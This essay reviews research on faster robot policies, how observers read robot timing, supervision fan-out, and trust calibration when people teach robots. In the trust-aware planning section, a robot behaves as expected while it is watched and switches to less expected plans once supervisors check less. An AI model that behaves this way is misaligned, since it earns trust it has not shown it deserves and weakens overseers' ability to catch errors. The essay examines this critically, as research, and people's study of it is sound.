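The simplest way to speed up a robot is to skip some of the recorded positions. The robot makes larger movements between positions but still goes through every stage of the task, so this isn't a shortcut in the sense used so far. In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) tried two versions on a robot arm. In the first, they trained the robot on the original demonstrations and then skipped some of the movements it produced. The arm missed small but necessary movements, such as lining up its gripper behind a cup before pushing it. The scene also changed more between camera images than it ever had in training.

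The second version thinned out the demonstrations before training, so the robot in effect learned from faster ones. This was the better approach, but keeping only one position in four sharply reduced success. The arm often missed a cup it should have picked up, or knocked a cup it should have slid across the table.

They then thinned out the demonstrations selectively. They used a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text, to mark the parts of each demonstration video that needed precision. For a plug-insertion task, the researchers kept every position in those parts and one in three elsewhere. In another task, the arm carried a tower of loose blocks. An older method, based only on how complicated the path is, marked the carrying as safe to speed up because the arm moved in a straight line, and the tower fell apart. The vision-language model marked the carrying as needing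 precision. Over five tasks, the selectively trained robots were about 2.13 times as fast as robots trained on the original demonstrations, and they succeeded about as often or more often.

Yuan and colleagues leave the trained policy as it is and add a second one that controls only the speed. The second policy chooses a multiplier v from a fixed list, such as 2 for double speed, and learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives a speed reward of α × v^β, where α sets how much speed counts compared with success, plus a reward for completing the task. The exponent β makes a surprising difference. If the task takes L steps at normal speed, it takes L/v steps at a constant multiplier v, so the speed rewards add up to:

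(L / v) × α × v^β = α × L × v^(β − 1)

With β = 1, v cancels out of the total reward. A faster robot collects more reward at each step but has fewer steps, so it gains almost nothing by hurrying. With β = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total. Yuan and colleagues used β = 2, which gave the best combination of speed and success in their tests.

Their robots completed six tasks more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy. When pouring almonds, the robot opened the container and picked up the can at high speed, slowed down to pour, then sped up again to put the can back. The real robot's success rate was slightly lower in some cases, which the researchers attributed to stopping the training early.

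Other researchers take the pace from people who can work faster. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, trained a model on two kinds of recordings, some made by remote control and some by people moving a gripper with their own hands. For every two centimetres of a path, the model predicts how fast a person with a handheld gripper would move. The researchers keep the path of a slow demonstration but give it a new clock:

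new time at point s = ∫ ds′ / v(s′), from the start of the path to s

Here v(s′) is the predicted speed at each point. A pause in the recording covers no distance, so it takes no time on the new clock.

*EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) does something similar with videos of people performing the task by hand. It divides each video and each robot demonstration into phases, such as approach, grasp and release, and speeds up each robot phase according to how its length compares with the human one. On two tasks, straightening a rope and moving a stack of blocks, success rose by 25 percentage points on average and successful attempts took 36.5% less time. A rope straightens more easily if the robot swings it quickly, so moving slowly makes that task harder.

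| Study | Task | Original pace | Faster policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues | Inserting a plug | 53.3% success, 46.1 s | 63.3% success, 19.3 s |
| Moon and colleagues | Stacking three cups | 29 of 30, 6.02 s | 29 of 30, 3.50 s |
| Moon and colleagues | Folding a towel | 29 of 30, 5.52 s | 30 of 30, 3.85 s |

There are limits to speeding up a robot. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues skipped so many positions that the arm's motors could no longer keep up, success fell by nearly 30% on both tasks they tried. The attempts weren't much shorter, because the robot spent the time it had saved correcting its mistakes. In Moon and colleagues' tests, a robot trained on only the fastest quarter of the cup-stacking demonstrations did poorly, succeeding in 9 of 30 attempts.

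Most of these robots are fast compared with a person operating them by remote control, but not compared with a person working by hand. A 15-second tape-cutting job, sped up 2.4 times, would take about six seconds, which is still slower than by hand. Moon and colleagues' model can't exceed a pace that some demonstrator has shown. Oh and colleagues match the number of recorded steps in each robot phase to the human one, but their videos of people have about twice as many steps per second as their robot recordings. If the robot acts at the rate at which it was recorded, a retimed phase should still take about twice as long as the human one. Scheutz's imaginary furniture builder would be much faster than these robots, since it works faster than any human could.

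### Which moments go by quickly

Selective methods tend to slow the robot down when it touches objects and speed it up as it moves between them. This suits a teacher who is worried about spills, but is less helpful to one who is worried that the robot has the wrong goal, because its choice between the red cup and another one shows as it reaches, before the gripper touches anything.

In the earlier two-cup example, an observer watching a straight reach was 71% sure of the goal halfway through. If the reach takes two seconds, the observer then has one second to step in before the hand arrives. At four times the speed, the observer has a quarter of a second, roughly the time a person needs to react to a simple signal. The path's formal legibility does not change, because the model calculates it from distances and doesn't include how long the observer has to think.

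Moon and colleagues' retiming doesn't follow this pattern. It typically sped the arm up by a factor of 1.57 near grasps and releases but only 1.28 in between. People are especially hesitant around a grasp when they control a robot remotely, and much less so when they hold the gripper themselves.

Faster policies can also be easier to follow. In one of Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to sort fruit onto a plate and containers into a basket. At the original speed, it often switched targets while it was already moving towards an object. The accelerated robot dealt with one object at a time. An observer would have had more time to guess the slower robot's target, but the target would often have changed after a correct guess.

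Speed can also make a robot seem to have the wrong goal. The robots in *VOLT* plan 32 movements at once and carry out 20 per second, so one plan can cover 1.6 seconds. Where the demonstrations keep only one position in four, that plan covers 6.4 seconds of the original demonstration. If a teacher tests the robot by swapping the cups just after it has made a plan, the arm may go to the red cup's old position. The robot then seems to be following the leftmost rule, but it may not have acted on a new image yet. To test which rule the robot has learned, a teacher should move the cups before it starts.

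### What people read into speed

Dragan and Srinivasa had tried to keep timing out of their experiments on legible motion. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) kept the path the same and changed only the timing as a robot arm carried a cup from a table to the handover point.

The researchers first asked open questions. Sixty-one people each watched the robot arm move with eight of 20 timings, described the robot and guessed what was in the cup. Many described the movement as smooth or jerky, and many called the robot "careful", "hesitant" or something similar. The most common guesses about the cup were "water" and "nothing". The researchers turned these answers into five scales from 1 to 7 and tested them with 40 new people, who each saw the arm move slowly and quickly, with and without a pause.

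| What people rated | Faster movement | A pause on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Competence | No clear effect | Lower |
| Naturalness | No clear effect | Lower |
| Disposition (negative to positive) | No clear effect | Lower |
| Weight of the object | Lighter | No clear effect |

Pausing had a bigger effect than speed on how confident the robot seemed. The versions with a pause took no longer overall, so people were reacting to the stop itself. Some commented that the robot seemed to be planning, or trying to locate something. In another experiment with 40 people, more changes of speed made the robot seem less competent and less confident. Of the patterns that changed speed, people rated starting fast and then slowing down most favourably, apparently because it looked like the robot was preparing to hand over the cup.

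Zhou and colleagues explain the confidence ratings with a model much like the one for reaching. The observer supposes that the robot learns about its surroundings as it moves, and that it wants to finish quickly but also to end up well informed. An unsure robot has more to learn, so it should take longer. In its simplest form, the cost of a movement is:

C = k × duration + 1 / (certainty at the end)

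The robot's final certainty is its initial certainty plus whatever it gains on the way. As before, the probability that a robot will choose a given timing falls exponentially with the timing's cost C, in proportion to exp(−λC). To account for pauses, the full model includes the assumption that a robot sees better when it moves slowly, and best when it stands still.

Suppose a sure robot starts with a certainty of 1 and an unsure one with 0.5, and each second of movement adds 1. Each robot can move for either one second or three, with k = 0.15 and λ = 10. The sure robot's costs are 0.65 for the fast movement and 0.70 for the slow one, so it moves fast 62% of the time. The unsure robot's costs are 0.82 and 0.74, so it moves fast only 31% of the time. An observer who thinks both kinds of robot are equally common should be about 67% confident that the robot is sure after seeing a fast movement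 (0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31)), and about 35% confident after a slow one.

This inference works only if the robot's certainty affects its speed. If an engineer has skipped enough positions to make both certain and uncertain robots fast, a fast movement doesn't indicate certainty, and the observer should stay at 50%. People who reason as they did in the experiment will still estimate about 67%. Moon and colleagues' clock also removes the teacher's pauses from the demonstrations, and pauses were the cue that most lowered perceived confidence and competence. A robot trained this way may look sure of itself because of how its engineers processed the data.

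A robot's pauses are weak evidence that it is unsure what to do. Novices often hesitate at the remote controls, and a robot that imitates them can reproduce their hesitation. It may then pause in front of the red cup because its teacher once did, rather than because it is unsure which cup to take.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with average confidence ratings, compared with about 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random numbers. That is encouraging, but there were only eight timings, the model had three adjustable parameters, and it has not yet been tested on new robots and tasks. The experimental results are therefore stronger evidence than the model's explanation of them.

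The effect on perceived weight matters because a teacher often has to judge the scene as well as the robot. Someone who sees an arm move a cup quickly across the table may conclude that the cup is empty. If it is full, they have misjudged the risk, and perhaps also whether the robot completed the previous step of filling it.

### Robots that seem to be good students

In *Effects of Gaze and Arm Motion Kinesics on a Humanoid's Perceived Confidence* (2021), Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues asked 167 people online to imagine that they had taught a robot a physical task and were watching it practise. The speed and smoothness of the robot's arm movements changed how confident, eager to learn and attentive to the task it seemed. Hesitant and jerky movements made it seem less confident, according to O'Neill's *It's All About Confidence, Baby!*, a student paper that summarises the experiment.

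*Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* also covers how proficient and goal-driven the robot seemed. Proficiency is the rating closest to task understanding, and Aliasghari (2021) reports in his thesis, *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, that it also changed with gaze, speed and pauses. The researchers were adjusting the robot's manner without teaching it anything. If manner alone can change how proficient a robot seems, a teacher could easily prefer the smoother of two robots that have learned the same thing.

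In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) separately varied the timing of each phase of a small robot arm's movement as it moved a piece in a board game. The ten participants rated the robot as more intelligent when it stopped for longer before lifting the piece. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that pauses make a robot look less competent. The position of the pause might explain the difference, because a stop before a grasp might look like thought, while one halfway through a movement might look like doubt.

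The result is too weak to show whether timing affected the ratings. Seven ratings and six timing changes give 42 possible comparisons for the physical robot. If timing had no effect, chance alone should produce about four results with p below 0.1 and two with p below 0.05. Tashiro and colleagues report five and two, respectively.

Their experiment does suggest a more basic problem, which is that observers can miss what a robot's movement is meant to convey. They first asked eight people to move a piece in a way that showed they wanted their opponent to take it, and most paused longer before lifting it. When the robot did the same, observers read the pause as intelligence. Even if that effect is real, observers did not read the pause as an invitation to take the piece.

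All of this evidence about observers is indirect. Participants in these timing experiments rated their impressions of a robot but never had to distinguish a robot that had learned the intended task from one that had learned something else. The studies of faster policies measured the robots' success and speed, but not what observers understood.

The new methods would make a direct test fairly easy to run. Yuan and colleagues' speed policy controls the pace of a separate task policy, so researchers could run the "red" and "leftmost" robots from the experiment proposed earlier at normal and double speed, then compare the discrimination scores. The test would need a rearranged scene, where the movements contain evidence that a hurried observer could miss.

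### Two arms and one pair of eyes

When a robot works with both arms, the observer has to divide their attention. Psychologists test this with identical dots that move around a screen. A few flash at the start, and people try to keep track of them. They typically manage about four, and fewer when the dots move quickly or come close together. Robot arms are harder to mix up than dots because they are attached to something. But a teacher needs to know what each arm is doing and not just where it is, so the limit is probably lower than four.

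Consider the robot that butters toast with one hand and pours coffee with the other. Suppose the teacher watches each hand for two seconds in turn, and moving the cup under the spout takes one second. If the teacher looks at N hands in turn for g seconds each, the chance of seeing at least part of an event that lasts d seconds is:

(g + d) / (N × g)

With two hands, the chance of seeing the event is 75%. If the robot works twice as fast, the event takes half a second and the chance drops to 62.5%. With four hands, the chance is 37.5% at the original speed and 31% at double speed. People also notice things out of the corner of their eye, so the real figures may be higher. Still, the comparison suggests that adding hands can make a robot harder to follow than speeding them up.

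The results from the model of reaching are more mixed. Suppose an observer who sees one arm move is 71% sure of its goal. If two arms are doing unrelated jobs, the observer's best guess will be right for both about half the time (0.71 × 0.71). With four such arms, it will be right for all of them about a quarter of the time.

If two arms are reaching for the same two cups and can't both take the same one, only two combinations are possible. The odds for each arm were 2.4 to 1, so the odds for the pair are 2.4 × 2.4, or 5.8 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. The pair is easier to read than either arm alone, as long as the observer knows the arms are coordinated and manages to watch both.

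Simultaneous actions also raise the question of whether a robot is coordinating its actions or following fixed timings, which doesn't come up when it does one thing at a time. The coffee-making hand must not pour until the cup is under the spout. A robot could have learned to wait for the cup, or to start pouring four seconds after it begins, which works if the other hand always needs three seconds to put the cup in place. Either way, the robot makes the same breakfast, with the same movements at the same times.

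This is the red-cup problem again, with timing instead of position. To find out which rule the robot has learned, a teacher has to hold the cup back for a few seconds and see whether the other hand waits. Looking more closely at both hands wouldn't help. Speeding up the whole robot wouldn't help either if both hands speed up equally, because the cup would still arrive first. Yuan and colleagues' speed policy, for example, applies one multiplier to the planned movements of both arms.

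Errors in two-handed work are harder to spot because it can look odd even when it is correct, as the earlier comparison of parallel and sequential plans showed. A teacher used to seeing several actions at once may see coffee start to flow while the cup is still moving and mistake this for efficiency.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

With several robots, researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number that one person can supervise. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before it needs attention, and how long the person then has to spend on it:

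fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone) / (time it needs attention) + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, a person can attend to three other robots before the first needs attention again. The fan-out is therefore 60/20 + 1 = 4.

The operator spends part of those 20 seconds working out what the robot has been doing. If its behaviour is so unclear that each visit takes 40 seconds, the fan-out falls to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5. In practice, the operator can handle two robots, with some time to spare.

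A robot that works twice as fast reaches its next problem in half the time, so it may need attention after 30 seconds instead of 60. If each visit still takes 20 seconds, the fan-out is 30/20 + 1, which is also 2.5. The team still gets more done than the original four robots, because 2.5 robots at double speed do the work of five at the original speed. But if the faster robots are also harder to understand and each visit takes 40 seconds, the fan-out falls to 30/40 + 1 = 1.75, and the team does the work of only 3.5 of the original robots. A company that measures only how fast each robot works would miss this loss.

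These numbers are illustrative, and the formula is idealised because it assumes that robots need help at regular intervals and never two at once. It also assumes that people notice when a robot needs help, and this assumption is a bigger problem for a teacher. A supervisor with no reason to doubt the robot that follows the leftmost rule might leave it alone for ten minutes at a time. With visits of 20 seconds, that gives a fan-out of 31. Fan-out can therefore be high because the robots have understood their tasks or because their supervisors see no reason to check.

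### Slow replay and step-by-step playback

When a robot moves too fast to follow, observers can record it and play the recording back slowly. If it has several arms, they can watch the recording once for each arm. A slow replay could show that the breakfast robot started pouring before the cup was in place, even if nothing spilled.

An ordinary slow-motion replay isn't ideal for the new policies, because their speed varies. The almond-pouring robot already moved slowly as it poured, so playing the whole recording at half speed would draw out the pouring and might still show the reach too quickly. The speed policy sets a multiplier for each stretch of movement, which software could store. A player could then slow each stretch by that factor, so that a reach at four times the normal speed plays at quarter speed and a grasp at double speed plays at half speed. The viewer would see the whole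 task at about the pace of the demonstration.

Slow replay may also change what people think of the robot. In recordings that Zhou and colleagues showed to participants, slower movement made the robot look less confident and the cup look heavier. A slowed-down recording of a fast movement could create the same impressions. Viewers who know that the recording is slowed down may allow for this, but it would be sensible to put a clock on the screen and to ask them what the robot did rather than how confident it looked.

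Replay also takes time. If the supervisor in the fan-out example reviews the last ten seconds of each robot's work at quarter speed, each visit grows by 40 seconds to 60, and the fan-out drops from 4 to 2. Reviewing everything would cancel much of the benefit of fast robots. Replay makes more sense for a sample of attempts, or for the first attempts after a robot has learned something new. It also comes too late to stop a spill, so supervisors still need a chance to correct the robot while it is moving.

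Step-by-step playback saves some of this time. Software divides the recording into steps, such as "picks up cup" and "places cup under spout", which the viewer goes through one at a time. A person or program has to decide where each step begins and ends, and this is easy to get wrong, as researchers found when working on faster policies. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues removed the guidelines and examples they had given their vision-language model, it still got the order of events right but tended to end each step too early. Robots trained with those labels sped up while they were still grasping, and success at inserting the plug fell to 31.7%, from 63.3% with the full method.

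A viewer might see a step labelled as a completed grasp before the fingers have closed. Oh and colleagues refined their step boundaries using physical events, such as the moment the gripper closes, and a playback tool could do the same.

Simultaneous actions need more care because a list puts them in sequence. If the list has "places cup" before "pours coffee", the viewer will assume the first step ended before the second began. A chart with a separate row for each arm would show the overlap.

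Both remedies help only when the robot's behaviour contained the evidence but went by too fast to follow. A slow replay of the cutlery-sorting robot could show whether its camera was pointing at each fork before the robot picked it up, but not whether the image affected where the fork went. To find that out, the teacher would have to put a spoon among the forks and watch what the robot does with it.

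## Trust after unexpected behaviour

After watching a robot do something odd, a teacher has to decide whether to let it do the task unsupervised next time. A replay may show what happened, but the decision also depends on how much the teacher trusts the robot.

Suppose the robot with the leftmost rule succeeds in 90% of attempts when the red cup is on the left and in 10% when it isn't, and that both arrangements are equally common. A teacher who expects it to succeed half the time has the right amount of trust on average, but will check the robot too often when the red cup is on the left and too rarely when it isn't. A teacher with calibrated trust would expect about 90% success in the first arrangement and 10% in the second. According to *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), trusting a robot too little leads people to watch it needlessly or refuse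 to work with it, and trusting it too much can give it a dangerous amount of freedom.

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They can also measure reliance, which is how people act around the robot, such as whether they leave it alone or stand within its reach. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) measured both. The people supervising their robot also had a separate task, and the researchers measured how willing they were to work on that task while the robot worked by itself. By this measure of reliance, explaining what behaviour to expect helped counteract the novelty of seeing a new robot in an unfamiliar place.

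Reliance is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people may watch a new robot out of interest or be too busy to watch one they distrust.

### Getting used to odd motion

People might get used to a robot that moves strangely but consistently. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested this in three experiments with HERB, the two-armed robot from their work on legibility.

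In the first study, 25 people recruited online watched HERB reach for a bottle in 13 different situations. To make learning as easy as possible, the researchers used a single task, started with the simplest reaches and told people to try to learn how the robot moved. Before and after this training, participants imagined how HERB would reach in six test situations. They then chose which of three videos matched their expectation. One of the three showed HERB's real motion.

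Participants' accuracy in predicting HERB's motion rose from 62% to 77% after training, and reached 84% for situations included in the training. It didn't improve for two bottle positions that the researchers had left out. Participants seem to have overestimated how much they had learned. They rated their confidence that they could predict HERB's motion at 5.76 out of 7, and gave the same average score for how much the videos helped them predict it in new situations.

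In the second experiment, the researchers made HERB move its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of how people reach. Accuracy started at 34%, about the level of guessing, and rose only to 48%. When the options included the more natural motion, slightly more people chose it than chose the motion they had just studied. People who trained on 21 examples did no better than those who trained on 13, and those who trained on 29 did worse, although the researchers warn that the drop could be due to chance.

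The third experiment tested comfort by asking sixteen people to stand as close to the real robot as they could while still feeling sure that its arm wouldn't hit them when it reached. After watching the training videos, they stood about 19 centimetres closer. Their comfort ratings hardly changed, from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect.

On average, people now stood at almost exactly the safe distance, but half stood too close, including five of the eight who had seen the natural motion and three of the eight who had seen the odd one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it discourages overtrust. The difference between five people and three is much too small to show this, and even the overall increase in overtrust was only marginally significant.

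Familiarity can therefore make moderately odd motion more predictable, but mostly in situations like those people have already seen. A teacher who has watched the leftmost-cup robot a hundred times may know exactly how its arm will move when the cups are in their usual arrangement, but still expect it to take the red cup when they are rearranged.

### Showing people the robot's decisions

Seeing how a robot chooses its actions might give people a better basis for trust. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used 64 human demonstrations to teach a robot to open medicine bottles. Some caps open only when pushed or pinched, and an onlooker can't see how hard someone is pressing, so the demonstrators wore a glove that recorded force.

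The robot's software had a planner, which proposed the next action based on the sequences people had used, and a touch model, which proposed the next action based on the forces at the gripper. The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times and did best when it used both.

The researchers then showed 150 people one successful and one failed attempt to open the same bottle. Participants saw the video either alone or with one of four kinds of explanation. They rated how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle, on a scale from 0 to 100. Then they watched a new attempt without explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight options.

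| Explanation | Trust, compared with video alone | Predictions, compared with video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's decisions, in real time | Higher | Better |
| Gripper forces, in real time | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both, in real time | Higher | Better |
| Text summary after each attempt | No clear difference | Better |

The two displays that included the planner's decisions also produced more trust than the text summary. The touch model was important for opening the pinch-cap bottle, but showing people the forces did not clearly raise their trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that raise trust the most are not necessarily the ones that contribute most to performance.

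Higher trust wasn't necessarily better calibrated, though. All five groups judged the same robot after seeing it succeed once and fail once, so the displays changed how much people trusted it without changing how good it was. Testing calibration would have required comparing trust ratings with success rates, for example across easy and difficult bottles.

Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a predictable robot more. But a person can correctly predict that a robot is about to make a mistake. The text group made better predictions than the video-only group but didn't report clearly more trust, which suggests that prediction accuracy and reported trust don't measure the same thing.

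The evidence on prediction is also stronger than the evidence on trust. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require p-values below 0.005. The improvements in prediction from the two displays with the planner's decisions would still be significant (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but none of the differences in trust would be (p-values between 0.019 and 0.030).

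### When a robot fails its teacher

People might be more forgiving of a robot they have taught themselves. In *Effect of Domestic Trainee Robots' Errors on Human Teachers' Trust*, Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues expected teachers to ignore the robot's small mistakes. To test this, they first asked 173 people to rate how severe different food preparation errors were, then gave 139 others the experience of teaching a robot.

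Teachers' opinions of the robots improved as the robots got better at the task. But Aliasghari reports in his thesis that, contrary to expectation, even a small error could significantly damage trust. Large errors did more damage, and the size of the effect was related to the teacher's personality.

*A matter of consequences* reports that a robot's errors affected trust more when they came at the beginning and had severe consequences. In one study, 154 people followed an interactive story about a robot with human-like abilities. In another, six people met a real robot repeatedly over three weeks.

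People have some reason to lose more trust after an early error than after a later one. A simple estimate of a robot's reliability is (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). If a robot succeeds once and then fails, the estimate drops from 67% to 50%. If it fails after nine successes, the estimate drops only from 91% to 83%, because there is more evidence in its favour. However, this estimate assumes that the robot's ability stays the same. A learning robot makes many of its errors early, before it has had much practice, so a teacher who still counts them later is judging the robot by a policy it no longer uses.

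Failure can also make people doubt their own teaching. In *The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers*, Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay (2021) examined this loss of self-trust alongside the loss of trust in the robot. In *Learning from Demonstrations*, Gietl (2025) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot to pick up and place objects in virtual reality, and varied how good the robot was at the start and how quickly it learned. He asked how confident people were in their ability to teach, but didn't measure their trust in the robot.

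People generally thought better of the robot that learned quickly. Their confidence in their own teaching depended on whether the robot eventually succeeded, regardless of how fast it learned. This result comes from an exploratory analysis Gietl added afterwards, so it needs confirmation.

If it holds, teachers' confidence in their lessons will sometimes be wrong in the same way as their trust in the robot. The teacher in the red-cup example sees the robot succeed repeatedly, and so has good reason to be confident in the lessons, even though they never distinguished between the two rules.

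### Expected plans first, cheaper plans later

The plan that people expect from a robot is often not the most efficient one. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2021) proposes that the robot choose expected plans while trust is low and more efficient, less expected ones once trust is high. This approach relies on people watching a robot less as they come to trust it.

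In the model, trust has several levels, and at level i the supervisor watches the robot with probability ω(i). An expected plan always raises trust by one level, unless it is already at the top. If the robot chooses an unexpected plan, then:

P(trust rises) = 1 − ω(i)

P(trust stays the same) = ω(i) × p

P(trust falls) = ω(i) × (1 − p)

Here p is larger the closer the plan is to what the supervisor expected. If the supervisor wasn't watching, they find out only that the robot reached its goal, so their trust rises unless it is already at the top level. If the supervisor is watching, they will probably stop the robot partway, which wastes its work so far and leaves the task unfinished. The robot acts to minimise its expected costs over many tasks, giving later costs less weight.

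Zahedi and colleagues tested the idea with 79 people, nearly all of them students, who supervised a robot in a computer game for ten rounds. Each round, they could watch the robot or earn 100 extra points by labelling pictures. They gained 100 points when the robot reached its goal and lost 200 when it failed. If they watched the robot and stopped it, they got 50. The map on their screen differed from the robot's, so the robot's most efficient route looked either impossible or needlessly long.

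Each trust level had its own task. The table shows how often people in the three comparison groups watched the robot, how demanding each of the two plans was for the robot, and which plan the trust-aware robot chose.

| Trust level | Chance of watching | Cost of expected plan | Cost of cheapest plan | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 72% | 8 | 6 | Expected |
| 2 | 64% | 12 | 6 | Expected |
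| 3 | 52% | 17 | 8 | Cheapest |
| 4 (highest) | 23% | 500 | 19 | Cheapest |

In the last round, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for one that chose between the plans at random and 0.39 for one that always chose the lowest-cost plan. A robot that always chose the expected plan gained trust at least as quickly as the trust-aware robot, but its total cost, including the time people spent watching, averaged 3,170, compared with 156.

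Almost all of this difference must come from the fourth task, in which the researchers had set the cost of the expected route at 500. At the other levels, ten rounds would have a total cost of at most 170, plus about 30 minutes of watching. In those tasks the expected plan's cost was at most a little over twice the lowest possible, so a trust-aware robot would usually save much less.

The assumption that people watch less as their trust grows fits the data well, but how often they watch also depends on the points at stake. If a participant thinks the robot will succeed with probability q, labelling pictures earns an average of 300q − 100 points. Watching earns an average of 50 + 50q, if they stop the robot whenever it would have failed. Labelling therefore earns more once q is above 60%. If the penalty for failure were 1,000 points instead of 200, q would have to be above about 90%. The same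 level of trust can lead to very different amounts of checking, so rates from a game are a poor guide to how often someone would check a robot in their kitchen.

The researchers also excluded participants who had watched three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of the robot's behaviour. That is understandable, but it probably removed many of the people who relied on the robot most. In one comparison of trust over time, the exclusion seems to have left 29 of the original 44 participants.

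The most important assumption is that the robot's model of the task is correct. If it is, a supervisor loses nothing by not watching. Zahedi and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't always be correct, and suggest that a robot unsure of its model should allow for the chance that it will fail while nobody is watching. It should attach a large penalty to such failures, so that it doesn't lead the supervisor to trust it completely. This would help a robot that has reason to doubt its model, but one that learned the leftmost rule from perfectly consistent lessons may have no such reason.

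### Trust the robot has not earned

A robot that makes its behaviour look expected can earn trust it doesn't deserve. Trust-aware planning shows how this could happen. Supervisors watch most closely at the low trust levels, where the robot chooses expected plans, so they see a poor sample of what it will do later. At the top level, they would miss about three in four of its unexpected plans. This does no harm unless the robot's map is wrong, in which case the supervisor is watching least just as the robot begins to act on the error.

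Explanations can also lead people to trust a robot too much. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, note that manually written explanations can help maintain trust in a system that is less than 100% reliable. That is useful when people would otherwise give up on a good robot, but harmful when they trust a robot more than its reliability justifies.

People can check a robot's explanation against what it does later. If a robot says it took the long way round because a corridor was blocked, its supervisor can go and look, or clear the corridor and see whether the robot uses it. If it says it took a cup because the cup was red, the teacher can move the red cup and see whether the robot still takes it. People can't check a smooth, confident movement in this way, because it doesn't include a stated reason.

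The bottle-opening study gives this reply some support. People who had seen the planner's decisions were better at predicting a new attempt in which the decisions weren't shown, so the display must have given them accurate information about how the robot would behave. But the new attempt was with the same bottle, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations would still help people predict what the robot would do in an unfamiliar situation.

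To discover that a robot's explanation is false, someone has to be watching when a true explanation would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a new arrangement of cups is such a situation and comes up in one attempt in ten. At the lowest trust level in the game, where people watched 72% of the time, a supervisor would see a new arrangement about once every 14 attempts, compared with about once every 43 at the highest level. A false explanation that increases trust can therefore take longer to discover.

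Teachers can avoid this by deciding in advance how often to check and keeping to that rate even when they feel sure of the robot.

### After a successful shortcut

Most research on lost trust is about failures, and the usual remedy in research on repairing trust is an apology. *Explanations and trust* (2023) points out that unexpected behaviour may not be an error, so an apology may be out of place. For example, a robot that has found a better route may still need to explain its behaviour, even though it has no reason to apologise.

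Kox and colleagues had 82 people carry out a virtual military mission with a robot after learning how it was supposed to reach the goal. During the mission, the robot departed from the plan, with a better result than the original plan would have given for some participants and a worse one for others. In each case, the robot explained itself to some participants and not to others.

Trust fell when the robot behaved unexpectedly without explaining why, but stayed stable when it gave an explanation. The explanation did not make people find the mission more demanding. The outcome affected trust in much the same way whether or not the robot had explained itself, so the explanation apparently helped about as much after a bad result as after a good one.

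This suggests that the explanation raised trust without helping people tell good departures from bad ones. They weren't necessarily wrong to respond like this, since a sensible decision can turn out badly, and Kox and colleagues discuss the common bias of judging decisions by their results. The study also had only about 20 people for each combination of explanation and outcome, so it could easily have missed a difference.

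The supervision game provides less direct evidence. The robot that always took the most efficient route followed plans that worked, yet trust in it was no higher after ten rounds than after one. But people who stopped it never saw that it would have reached the goal. Walker's small wheeled robot also seemed less competent when it made an unexplained detour, although it did what the man had asked. These results suggest that unexpected behaviour can reduce trust in a robot if nobody explains it, even when the robot completes its task, though they don't show by how much.

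Even a robot whose shortcuts usually work could lose trust over time. According to research that Kox and colleagues cite, failures lower trust more than successes raise it. If one failure cancelled out three successes, for instance, a robot would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to gain trust overall.

None of these experiments included a shortcut that only seemed to work. This kind may be the most dangerous for a teacher, because a false success can raise trust just as a real one does. Someone who believed the simulated hand was holding its object would have had no reason to trust it less.

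## Supervising and correcting a robot: what teachers catch and miss

A person who doubts a robot can take hold of its arm and move it elsewhere. If researchers know where the arm was going, they can check whether the robot needed the help. A trust rating is much harder to mark as right or wrong. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the failures that people caught and missed while supervising a robot arm in a laboratory at Yale University.

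### Sixty supervisors

Sixty people each watched the arm for 64 trials. In every trial it picked up a coloured shape and carried it to a board, where its task was to put the shape into the hole of the same colour. Participants could push the arm in another direction whenever they liked. When they let go, it carried on to the nearest hole.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact the robot followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment. Half the participants supervised a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of trials without help, and the rest supervised a strong one, which would have succeeded in 75%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the others missed the holes.

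The robot's motion was predictable, legible (by the formula described earlier) or illegible. In illegible motion, the robot headed at first for holes it didn't plan to use. Ten people saw each combination of strength and motion.

Wang and colleagues reported the opposite of what they had expected, which was that people would trust the strong robot more and therefore correct it later and miss more of its failures.

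| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

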